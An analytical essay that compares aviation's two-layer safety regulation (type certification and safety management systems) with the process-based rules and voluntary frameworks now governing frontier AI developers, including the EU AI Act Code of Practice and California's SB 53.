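# Safety management systems on top of aviation certification, and frontier AI without it

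## Two layers of aviation safety regulation, and the question for frontier AI

Aviation authorities regulate safety in two layers. The older, baseline layer consists of technical standards, design approvals, licences and operating rules that bind airlines and manufacturers regardless of what their managers decide. Authorities now also require these organisations to run a safety management system (SMS), a formal and continuous process for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking that the controls work and promoting safety. Governments and researchers have recently urged developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to adopt something similar. Those developers have no comparable baseline layer. No authority certifies the design of a frontier model as aviation authorities certify the design of an aircraft. The question is whether an SMS can work without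 that layer.

### What a safety management system does

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. Its guidance for airlines and other operators, *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), divides a safety management system (SMS) into four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the FAA regulation behind the guidance, describes a case that illustrates these components. An airline's pilots start to find landings at a particular airport more difficult than before, but each pilot knows only about their own landings.

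Safety policy has to be in place before this happens. The airline sets its safety objectives, assigns responsibilities and names an accountable executive, who has final authority over operations and must provide the money and staff the system needs. It also tells employees how to report hazards and encourages them to do so without fear of reprisal, because otherwise it may never hear about the landings.

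Safety risk management begins once several reports have come in. The managers responsible for flight operations describe the system (the crews, equipment, procedures and airport), ask what could go wrong, and estimate how likely and how severe an accident would be. Many operators enter these estimates in a table called a risk matrix. In the FAA's sample matrix, a catastrophic outcome counts as high risk if its likelihood is "remote" but low risk if it is "extremely improbable". If the managers find the risk unacceptable, they design a control, such as a changed approach procedure, and judge whether it would make the risk acceptable before they introduce it. They also notify the airport, which may be the only party able to fix the cause.

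In safety assurance, the airline uses audits, investigations and new reports from crews to check whether the change worked. If the landings stay difficult, the airline finds out whether crews are following the changed procedure. If they aren't, it corrects that. Otherwise, the procedure itself is at fault and the managers return to risk management. Safety promotion is the training and communication through which crews learn of the hazard, practise the new procedure and find out what to report next time.

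The airline sets its own acceptance criterion, the test for whether a remaining risk is low enough to proceed, and much of the later argument depends on this. The FAA requires a process for determining acceptable risk but lets each operator define its own levels of severity and likelihood. It notes that some define severity by the dollar value of the damage.

### The layer beneath

An airline exercises that freedom within limits set by regulation. Its aircraft must have a type certificate, which a regulator issues after finding that the design meets the applicable standards. The manufacturer applies separately for approval to produce the aircraft, and the FAA's *How it Works* divides the whole certification process into seven phases. Pilots and mechanics hold licences, and the airline holds an operating certificate. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024)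 describes how a major malfunction in flight leads to a review of the failed component's design, manufacture and maintenance.

The pilots in the example are licensed and are landing a certified aircraft, and the SMS deals with the risks that remain. The FAA guidance shows that this upper layer depends heavily on the lower one. The FAA expects managers to identify hazards from their experience and knowledge of the operation, but also from FAA requirements and the manufacturer's technical data. The guidance describes a fictional operator, Flyslow Aviation, that considers adding a new aircraft to its fleet. Flyslow examines pilot qualifications, mechanics' training, scheduling, crew rest and the supply of simulators. It does not need to examine whether the wings are strong enough, because the type certificate covers that. The FAA adds that an SMS is no substitute for compliance with other federal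 regulations.

### Three kinds of rule

A prescriptive rule states what an organisation must do or build and leaves little to its judgement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, uses runway markings as the example in its *Safety Management Manual*. Markings have to look the same everywhere, so the rule specifies them.

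A performance-based rule specifies the result and leaves the method open. For example, one ICAO standard requires an aircraft to carry enough navigation equipment for the crew to keep navigating if any one item fails. The standard does not name the equipment, so the operator chooses it and must then show the authority that it meets the requirement.

Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for and manage its own risks, without prescribing the design or the result. Coglianese and Lazer named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The requirement to run an SMS is management-based because it obliges an airline to have processes, such as one for identifying hazards, across all four SMS components.

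Official documents confuse these labels. The FAA calls its SMS regulation "performance-based", and ICAO's manual uses the same term for the duty to have a hazard-identification process. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of a study of high-hazard industries by the US scientific advisory body, rejects this usage because such rules require actions and never a specific outcome. Cary Coglianese, who sat on the study's committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, likewise write in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) that a management rule does not require a firm to show that the risk of a major accident has fallen. An inspector can test the navigation rule by assuming that one unit has failed and asking whether the rest suffice, but there is no such test for an SMS. ICAO itself warns of the operator that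 has a hazard-reporting system, as the regulation requires, but cannot show that the system is effective.

ICAO's standards on crew fatigue also combine prescriptive rules with management systems. They require every state to set prescriptive limits on flying and duty hours, but a state may authorise an airline to replace those limits with a fatigue risk management system for some or all of its operations. The state must set the limits even if it allows this, and an airline without the expertise to run its own system has to comply with them.

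### The order in which the layers arrived

The baseline layer came first, by about 75 years. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short biography of the first federal aviation regulator, commercial interests pressed the US government for safety standards because they feared chaos from unregulated aircraft and untested pilots. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. By the end of that year, MacCracken had issued regulations that required licences for aircraft, pilots and mechanics in interstate commerce and set air traffic rules. In 1927 the government awarded Type Certificate No. 1 to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane, and gave the first pilot licence to MacCracken after Orville Wright declined it because he no longer flew.

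Aviation adopted safety management systems (SMS) from other industries. In 2013, ICAO combined international standards for these systems into Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The earliest of those standards had applied since November 2001. *Aviation industry embraces SMS* (2006), a December article in the trade publication AIN, described SMS as just gaining traction in the United States. Congress ordered an SMS rule for airlines in 2010, the FAA issued it in 2015, and by 2018 every airline under the rule had an acceptable SMS.

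In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement for a safety management system to charter and air-tour operators and to companies that design and build aircraft, engines or propellers. Congress had mandated the extension to manufacturers in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply, a century after the first type certificate. The international standard is also still changing. The newest changes, in ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), apply from November 26, 2026.

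### Frontier AI and its safety frameworks

Many frontier AI developers have published a safety framework, a written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these documents with international risk-management standards. In a typical framework, the developer names certain severe risks in advance, sets capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model needs stronger precautions), and specifies what triggers an evaluation of a model against those thresholds. Some developers add channels for reporting incidents, or assessments by outsiders.

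The frameworks resemble an SMS in that the organisation looks for hazards in its own work, decides which of them matter and puts controls on those. The FAA justifies requiring an SMS on the grounds that operators and manufacturers are closest to the hazards and know most about their own products, and this reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI developers. But Ziosi and colleagues find that the frameworks often leave unstated what counts as a risk, why a threshold sits where it does, and how a test result translates into severity and likelihood. An airline manager has to settle that last question to fill in a risk matrix.

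Several publications apply lessons from aviation and other safety-critical fields to frontier AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts practices from aviation and nuclear power for AI developers, and recommends doing much of the risk management work before the final training run, when it is least burdensome. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists tools that could carry over from other safety-critical fields, including planned audits, redundant defences and the principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also notes that some frontier AI deployments already fit the usual definition of a safety-critical system. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* makes the comparison for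 a general audience, and criticises AI companies for working on safety separately, as the first aviation companies did.

Most of these proposals borrow from the upper layer, which a company can adopt by itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that researchers also look to the lower layer, studying the FAA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as possible blueprints for government oversight of AI. It finds this work "quite optimistic" about building on proven frameworks. That optimism needs an argument, because the framework proven in aviation combines both layers.

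### Three positions

One position is that an SMS needs a baseline layer. Aviation's legal texts lean this way. ICAO calls compliance with all its applicable standards the foundation of safety management, and says that managing risk does not excuse a state from complying with the rest of them. The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine management-system requirements with rules aimed at specific sources of risk. The argument for a baseline is that a firm that writes its own list of hazards and its own acceptance criterion can persuade itself to accept a profitable risk, so something outside the firm has to stop it. However, ICAO is describing how aviation law fits together, not reporting a trial in which an SMS failed on its own. The combination that the National Academies observe may also be partly a result of history, since in aviation at least the specific rules already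 existed.

Others hold that an SMS can substitute for a baseline layer, at least where nobody can write a good one. Coglianese and Lazer treat management-based regulation as an alternative to traditional regulation under the right conditions, and draw on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. A National Academies committee sees a use for it where risks arise from the particulars of each operation and may be complex and unknown to the regulator, which fairly describes frontier AI. But the committee adds that the regulator must be able to audit and enforce, and that firms must be capable of the planning asked of them, so even an SMS that replaces a baseline layer needs a competent inspector.

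A further position is that an SMS can come first and help to build the baseline layer. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) comes closest to a worked-out case for this. It argues from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary schemes can apply AI firms' expertise and resources to emerging risks. The hope is that firms will record hazards and near misses in a common form, and that regulators will later turn those records into standards. The step from records to standards looks weak, because the National Academies caution that near-miss data may not track the risk of major accidents closely enough to support enforceable targets, though such data can still help a regulator see whether its interventions are working.

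Aviation gives this last position less support than it seems to. The FAA ran a voluntary SMS programme from 2007, eight years before it first required an SMS. But the volunteers were already subject to the rest of aviation law, so the programme is a precedent for making a voluntary SMS compulsory, not for developing technical standards out of one.

The three positions are closer than they sound. People who believe good technical standards for frontier AI could be written today have little reason to settle for a substitute, while those who believe such standards are years away may accept an SMS in the meantime and will then care mostly about who inspects it.

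### What there is to go on

Nobody has run a controlled experiment comparing an SMS on top of a baseline layer with an SMS alone. The National Academies judge that systematic research is lacking altogether on which kinds of rule work and under what conditions, and that claims about their merits are too often anecdotal. The argument therefore relies on legal texts, regulatory theory, accident statistics, case histories and the conduct of AI developers so far. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* relies on similar evidence, plus expert assessments.

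To support its 2024 SMS rule, the FAA counted 248 accidents among charter and air-tour operators from 2015 to 2019, with 137 deaths, and identified 39 fatal or serious accidents that an SMS could have mitigated. The agency made that judgement in hindsight while proposing the rule, and one commenter objected that the accident descriptions gave no evidence that an SMS would have helped a pilot working alone. The FAA also cited "anecdotal evidence" from its volunteers, one of whom reported a substantial drop in the major risk categories it tracked. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $47.4 million a year but described the benefits only in words.

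A deeper problem is that the operators in that count were already working under the FAA's other rules. Comparing such operators with and without an SMS can show what an SMS adds to those rules, but even better statistics of this kind could not show how an SMS performs without them. That evidence has to come from industries where specific rules were thin or missing, and those industries differ from aviation, and from AI, in many other ways.

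## What aviation law puts beneath a safety management system

American law puts the SMS and the baseline layer beneath it in separate regulations, which makes it easier to see what each contributes. Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR) contains the duty to run an SMS. For a large airliner, much of the baseline layer is in Part 21, which governs the approval of designs, and Part 25, which contains the technical standards for them. These texts show which questions an SMS leaves to the baseline layer, though they can't prove that the arrangement prevents accidents. A company without a baseline layer has to answer those questions itself.

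### From application to certificate

Anyone may apply for a type certificate under Part 21, whose current text is in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. An aircraft manufacturer sends the FAA a three-view drawing and whatever preliminary data it has. The application date largely fixes the certification basis, the set of standards and special conditions that the design must meet. These are normally the standards in force on that date, so the manufacturer knows what it must meet before it does most of the design work. However, an application for an airliner lapses after five years unless the FAA agreed at the start to a longer period. A manufacturer that overruns must either apply again under current standards or accept standards from within the five years before it receives the certificate. If a manufacturer opts to meet a newer standard, it must also meet any others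 that the FAA finds directly related.

When the FAA finds that a product's "novel or unusual design feature" makes its existing standards inadequate, it issues special conditions, which are binding rules for that one product. These must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations. For airships and other unconventional aircraft without their own standards, the FAA assembles a certification basis from whichever existing standards fit, or from other criteria that it finds equally safe. Aviation law can therefore deal with new technology before anyone has written a standard for it, but only because earlier regulations have already established a level of safety for comparison.

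Special conditions are also one way standards develop. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that revised several Part 25 standards, the agency handled new flight-control technology through special conditions and case-by-case findings of equivalent safety before writing general standards for it.

Once the certification basis is settled, the applicant must show that the design meets every requirement in it and tell the FAA how it showed this. A method the FAA accepts for doing so is called a means of compliance. The agency publishes many, including those in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), but this guidance has no legal force and an applicant may propose another method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advises applicants to settle their means of compliance early. The part of EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* on cockpit equipment suggests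 that applicants list the applicable requirements and propose a means of compliance for each. It also warns them to expect closer scrutiny of designs that are more novel, complex or integrated.

The manufacturer inspects and tests the aircraft first. The FAA may then run any further tests it needs, and the manufacturer may not alter the aircraft between its own demonstration and the FAA's test. Reliability flight tests last at least 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before. If the manufacturer's test pilot is unwilling to make a required flight, testing stops until the manufacturer has corrected the problem.

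The FAA must then find that the design meets the requirements, or that other factors make it equally safe where it doesn't. It must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Because of this second finding, the FAA can reject a design that meets every written standard.

If the FAA makes both findings, the applicant is entitled to the certificate. The certificate includes the type design (the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes), the operating limitations, and the regulations the FAA has checked the design against. It covers only the design, so each aircraft that leaves the factory needs its own approval, which certifies that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

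### Changes and corrections after approval

The approval covers the design as the FAA examined it, so Part 21 also controls changes. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Almost every other change is major. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. Even for a small change to a system, the FAA expects the manufacturer to consider how it affects the original safety assessment, although the manufacturer may only need to state that the assessment still holds. This process depends heavily on how candidly manufacturers describe the size of a change, which became an issue in the Boeing 737 MAX case.

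Part 21 also requires manufacturers to report certain failures and defects. The eCFR text lists 13 kinds of occurrence, among them fires, engine failures and flight-control defects that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. A certificate holder must tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a failure or defect in its product has caused one of these, or that a defect that could cause one has escaped its quality system. If existing aircraft need correction, the manufacturer must send the FAA the data for an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or modify every affected aircraft. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying.

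The FAA can also reopen approvals that are decades old. In 2001 it ordered the holders of type certificates for most turbine-powered airliners, including designs approved as early as 1958, to review their fuel tank systems against specified Part 25 standards. If a design did not meet those standards, the manufacturer had to develop the necessary changes, normally within 18 months.

A few of these continuing duties include numerical limits. Manufacturers of twin-engine airliners approved for routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport must give operators the service information needed to keep in-flight engine shutdowns at or below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours (one in 50,000 hours), averaged over the world fleet. Manufacturers normally report the figures every month, and the FAA can compare them directly with the limit.

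### Pilots and operators

A type certificate depends on assumptions about who will fly the aircraft. EASA allows designers to assume a qualified crew, trained to use the equipment, because other regulations cover licensing, training and operating procedures. It treats all of these as complementary ways to prevent and manage crew error. It also admits that regulators were wrong in the past to accept designs known to contribute to errors on the grounds that training or procedures would make up for them.

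American law divides the work similarly. The statute behind the FAA's rules authorises separate certificates for airmen, air carriers and airports as well as for designs. Design certification also produces some operating rules directly. If a safety assessment relies on a periodic check for a hidden fault, the check can become a mandatory maintenance task for every operator of the type. If it relies on a crew action, that action goes into the flight manual. The FAA lets designers count on such an action only if it doesn't demand exceptional skill or strength.

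### One failure in a billion flight hours

The clearest example of an acceptance criterion set outside the company is 14 CFR 25.1309, which applies to nearly all the systems and equipment on an airliner. Engineers identify the aircraft's possible "failure conditions", which are states that affect the aircraft or the people in or near it and that result from one or more failures or errors. They classify each one by its effects and show that it is unlikely enough for its class.

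| Severity | Typical effect | Highest likelihood allowed | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
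| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The regulation expresses probabilities only in words, such as "extremely improbable", and the accompanying guidance gives the numbers. In 2024 the FAA added definitions of these terms to Part 25, so that an "extremely improbable" condition is one not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. The regulation also forbids any catastrophic condition that results from a single failure, so an applicant normally can't justify omitting a backup by calculating that a part will almost never break.

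The FAA traces the figure of one in a billion to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority reckoned at the time that a severe accident happened about once in every million flight hours. It estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, and concluded that in the new design all system failures together should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. To check this directly, somebody would have had to add up the probability of every dangerous failure on the aircraft. The authority considered that impractical, so it assumed that there were no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

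(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

These assumptions are rougher than the result suggests. The first step describes the accident record at the time and involves no argument about how much risk passengers ought to bear. European regulators thought it reasonable that new designs should do no worse. The number 100 has even less justification, and *AMJ25.1309*, the European authorities' own guidance, says that it is assumed "arbitrarily".

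The derivation also shows that the limit applies to each failure condition separately. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 6% chance of ever occurring, which fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable" reasonably well. A hundred such conditions would produce about six catastrophes. Real designs can do better, since many failure conditions may fall well below the limit, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to check the combined probability.

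The criterion is useful despite being arbitrary, mainly because it is the same for every manufacturer and a company can't relax it when a project runs late. A regulator in another field could get the same benefit from an equally arbitrary number. But it couldn't easily copy the first step, because the British authority had an accident rate to start from.

The FAA doesn't rely on the calculation alone either. Its guidance says meeting the numerical limits is "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence of compliance. Data on component failures are imprecise, so a result within a factor of three of the catastrophic limit can pass. The agency doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. Design mistakes don't count as failures. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts evidence of a disciplined development process, as in the software standard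 DO-178C. It has dropped probabilities for emergency evacuation equipment because it could not define suitable scenarios, and instead requires particular features or reliability demonstrations.

The baseline layer includes measurable technical limits, along with prescriptive rules or process requirements for cases where engineers can't calculate a probability. This narrows the difference between the baseline and the safety management system above it, although the FAA still has to accept the evidence before the aircraft enters service.

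### How the SMS rule attaches to the baseline

Part 5 requires an SMS only from those who hold or are seeking some other permission from the FAA, such as an airline's operating certificate or a manufacturer's design and production certificates. Anyone it covers is therefore also subject to other FAA requirements.

Under section 5.3(c) of the FAA's original regulation, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), an airline's SMS "must ensure compliance with the relevant regulatory standards" in the rest of the FAA's rules. The 2024 revision dropped this compliance requirement. Section 5.3 now contains definitions, and the general requirements have moved to section 5.5, which calls for the four SMS components, scaled to the organisation, and for continued maintenance of the system. The revision kept the narrower duty, also in the 2015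 regulation, to investigate reports of possible non-compliance.

The other regulations still bind airlines and manufacturers in their own right. But safety management systems are now connected to those regulations more through the certificates than through the wording of the general requirements. A government that copied the general requirements into another industry would get the processes without the standards that they accompany in aviation.

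In 2015, the FAA answered critics of its safety management regulation. Four aviation associations had asked it to define an "acceptable level of safety" because they feared that individual inspectors would otherwise invent their own definitions. The US Small Business Administration had wanted the agency to find and fill gaps in its regulations so that the same levels of safety would apply throughout the industry. The FAA replied that it had used "acceptable level of safety" only when referring to ICAO's standards and a recommendation from accident investigators. It said that each airline should measure its safety performance with the regulatory minimums as the baseline.

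This is good evidence that the American SMS depends on the lower layer, since the agency answered a question about acceptable risk by pointing to its other rules. But minimums help only where there is a rule, and no rule specified how difficult a landing could become before the airline in the earlier example had to act. For hazards of that kind, the airline still sets its own criterion.

Two trade associations called the rule process-based, while other commenters, including the aircraft maker Bombardier, called it performance-based. All of them wanted to avoid prescriptive rules. The FAA explained that it had specified basic processes and left the methods to each airline. A purely performance-based rule would have departed from ICAO's requirements, and American airlines might then have had trouble operating in countries that enforce them. The FAA therefore chose a process-based rule partly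 for international recognition, so the choice is weaker evidence than it might seem that the FAA thought processes were the best way to control risk.

The 2024 extension of Part 5 to manufacturers covers companies that hold both the type and production certificates for the same product, companies that produce under someone else's type certificate, and companies that license their type certificate to a producer. It doesn't cover companies that only make parts. Existing manufacturers had to submit an implementation plan for FAA approval by November 28, 2024, based on a summary of their processes, products, operating environment and resources. Their safety policy must include a code of ethics that makes safety the organisation's highest priority. Companies that hold both certificates must also send the FAA a summary of their employees' confidential safety reports every six months.

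None of this changes the standards in Part 25, and the FAA examines an SMS much less closely than it examines a wing. It approves a manufacturer's plan for building the system. Existing charter operators submit a declaration that they comply. Airlines that already had an SMS when the rules changed had to revise it, but the FAA dropped a proposal that would have required its acceptance of the revisions first. All of these companies must produce evidence if the FAA asks for it. An agency can rely on these lighter checks when it has already certified the aircraft and the airline.

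### One hazard in both layers

In an FAA example of a hazard that begins in a factory, a technician assembles an aircraft with a tool, unaware that it was calibrated incorrectly. Later, an airline's pilots notice minor but repeated problems with the flight controls. The FAA uses this example to show the value of an SMS, and leaves out what the baseline layer has done before the pilots notice anything.

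Under 14 CFR 25.671, as revised by the FAA in 2024, an airliner must be able to keep flying and land safely after any single failure in its flight controls other than a jam. It must also be able to do so if a control jams in any position it normally reaches, unless the jam happens just before touchdown. Probable malfunctions must have no more than minor effects, and the pilot must be able to counteract them easily. The designer must also shape or mark the parts to make incorrect assembly unlikely.

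These rules are hard to apply to a bad tool because it can damage several parts in the same way, including parts meant to back each other up. The FAA treats such failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If the designers anticipated the problem, the crew should face a fault they can handle and report.

Under the SMS, the pilots report the problem to the airline, whose managers see a pattern and notify the manufacturer. Part 5 requires the airline to report a hazard to a company that could address it, and requires the manufacturer to investigate the reports it receives. The manufacturer traces the fault to the tool, corrects its calibration process and inspects its tools more often. It then works out which aircraft it may have assembled with the bad tool and issues maintenance instructions to their operators. The FAA argues that without an SMS, the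 hazard might have gone unrecognised.

The manufacturer's legal duties go beyond the instructions that end the FAA's example. If the manufacturer concludes that the defect could interfere with normal control of the aircraft, it must report the defect within 24 hours. If the aircraft are unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires airlines to act even if they ignored the manufacturer's instructions.

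If the same manufacturer had the same SMS but no baseline layer, the pilots might still report the problem and the engineers might still find the tool. But the managers would have to decide for themselves how much trouble with the flight controls was acceptable, and they could resolve the mismatch between the aircraft and the drawings by changing the drawings. With a type certificate, that would be a change to an approved design. An honest company might handle the problem just as well without a certificate, but nothing in its SMS would force it to.

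### Six functions of the baseline layer

Neither the FAA nor ICAO lists what the baseline layer does for an SMS, but their texts suggest six functions. The baseline defines the product, sets an acceptance criterion, codifies known hazards and controls, provides an independent finding before use, licenses people and operations, and requires correction afterwards.

Defining the product matters because safety evidence applies to a particular product. The approved type design has to contain enough data for the FAA to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison, so 150 hours of test flights can support the approval of a thousand aircraft. If a company can change its product without telling anyone, its test results and records of past hazards may not apply to what it now sells.

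The baseline's acceptance criterion takes some decisions about risk away from the company, particularly those about failures that could destroy the aircraft, but the company still makes many others.

Codified hazards spare a new manufacturer from learning everything through its own accidents, but codification is slow. In 1999 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, recommended that airliners be able to survive a control jammed at any possible deflection. The FAA responded in 2024 by revising 25.671, and even then the standard covered only positions that a control normally reaches. An advisory group finished its recommendations on hidden failures in 2010, but EASA did not adopt them until 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024. Until then, American regulations did not prevent the certification of an aircraft in which an undetected fault and one more failure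 could together cause a catastrophe. An SMS can respond to a new hazard within days, so codifying hazards is the function for which a good SMS is the most plausible substitute. However, an SMS can draw only on what the company knows, while a rule also applies to competitors that have never met the problem.

The FAA's finding is only partly independent, because the manufacturer supplies the design data and performs most of the tests. The finding has force because the FAA must be satisfied before it issues the certificate, when it can still refuse and the aircraft is not yet carrying passengers. Under an SMS alone, the company would make that judgement itself.

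Licensing lets a designer assume a competent user. If anyone may use a product for any purpose, the designer must either make it safe for everyone or restrict access. An SMS can help with that work, but it can't create a class of qualified users. An SMS also governs only the organisation that runs it, while an airworthiness directive can require corrections to aircraft that the manufacturer sold years ago and no longer controls.

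Some of these functions require less technical knowledge than others. Even before anyone knew how to calculate a failure rate, a regulator could require a company to specify its product, submit it to an outside examiner, restrict who may use it and correct its defects. Part 21 contains one judgement of this looser kind, the finding that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. An acceptance criterion and a code of known hazards are harder to produce, because aviation built both largely from experience. The lack of good technical standards for a new technology is therefore a strong objection to copying Part 25 and a weaker one to copying Part 21, although an examiner without standards to apply will find it hard to justify a refusal.

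## What frontier AI rules put beneath company safety frameworks

Some regulation now lies beneath frontier AI developers' safety frameworks. European law requires developers to manage severe risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to make them withdraw a model from the market. A European code of practice lists detailed security measures, including the strength of the encryption. But developers do not need any authority's approval before they release a frontier model, and no authority has said how much risk is acceptable. Most of the new rules require developers to have a process, so they resemble the FAA's SMS regulation more than the technical standards beneath it.

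### Two laws and two voluntary arrangements

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details in ten commitments on safety and security. Signing the Code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, though it is not conclusive proof. Signing still matters a good deal because the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research group LawAI. The Code's status is therefore close to that of the FAA's published means of compliance, which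 also have no legal force.

An airline's safety manager would recognise most of the Code, because it contains the four SMS components under other names. Signatories assign responsibility for risk to particular levels of management, identify and analyse risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, monitor models after release and promote a "healthy risk culture".

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, leaves more to the developer. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check those disclosures. The report presents SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since regulating too early could entrench bad practice and waiting too long could leave people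 exposed. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

The two federal arrangements are voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a scheme through which developers can let the government test powerful models before release. On September 29, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories agreed on four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The two-page text leaves open the possibility that legislators will eventually turn these measures into law. Trump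 called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The table compares all four with the six functions of aviation's baseline layer.

| Function | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | Order of June 2 | Accord of September 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the product | Partly: the developer describes the model and reassesses it after material changes | Only to decide which models the law covers | Only to decide which models the government wants to test | No |
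| Sets an acceptance criterion | No: the developer writes its own | No: the developer writes its own | No | No: the developer writes its own |
| Codifies hazards and controls | Partly: four named risks and a list of security measures | Partly: names categories of catastrophic risk | Partly: singles out cyber capabilities | Partly: names hazards but leaves the controls open |
| Provides an independent finding before use | No: outside evaluators normally test the model, but nobody has to approve it | No | No: voluntary testing without approval | No: an auditor checks controls but doesn't approve models |
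| Licenses people and operations | No | No | No: the government may help choose early users | No |
| Requires correction afterwards | Yes: the Commission can demand changes or a recall | No: incident reports only | No | A promise to fix problems |

### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only after determining that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, using a criterion the signatory writes itself. For each of the main risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then explains why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework based mainly on the Code, made up of sample wording and placeholders that each company has to replace.

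These requirements have some value. A developer that has committed to a measurable tier and explained the choice to a regulator will find it more embarrassing to move the tier when a promising model crosses it. If it revises its framework, it must record how and why. But two developers could set their tiers far apart and both comply, whereas an aircraft manufacturer may not decide that its catastrophic failures can be a thousand times more likely than a competitor's.

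The Commission could narrow this gap by rejecting a weak justification, because the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever a company writes in its framework. It would have to do so without a published level of risk to cite.

Samwald and colleagues did include one rough standard of comparison in the Code. A developer can skip some steps, such as external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Models on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as references, provided that the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. The British authority did something similar for Concorde by starting from the existing accident record. However, the Code's comparison helps only with models that add no material risk. It doesn't cover models more capable than any before them, which most need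 an acceptance criterion.

### Where the rules do specify something

The Code is firmer about hazards. Every signatory must assess four risks, even if its managers find any of them far-fetched: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, starting from a list of examples that includes major accidents and concentration of power.

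The most technical requirements concern security. Signatories are to encrypt a model's unreleased parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) with at least 256-bit security, require more than one proof of identity for access, and check at least every six months which people and software have that access. They may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

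Signatories must also say which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include at least insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This comes close to a performance-based rule because an inspector could hire such a team and see whether it got in, much as an inspector of navigation equipment can assume that one unit has failed.

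These measures protect a model from theft. They do not limit what the model can do for a paying customer, and they no longer apply once the developer publishes the parameters. In aviation, by contrast, Part 25 sets standards for the design of the airplane itself, including its wings.

European lawmakers have written at least one rule about what AI produces, and no company's framework can override it. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This rule may have been easier to write than one on cyberattacks because an inspector can often recognise the forbidden material by looking at it, whereas code that exploits a software flaw may be part of an attack or part of the work of fixing the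 flaw.

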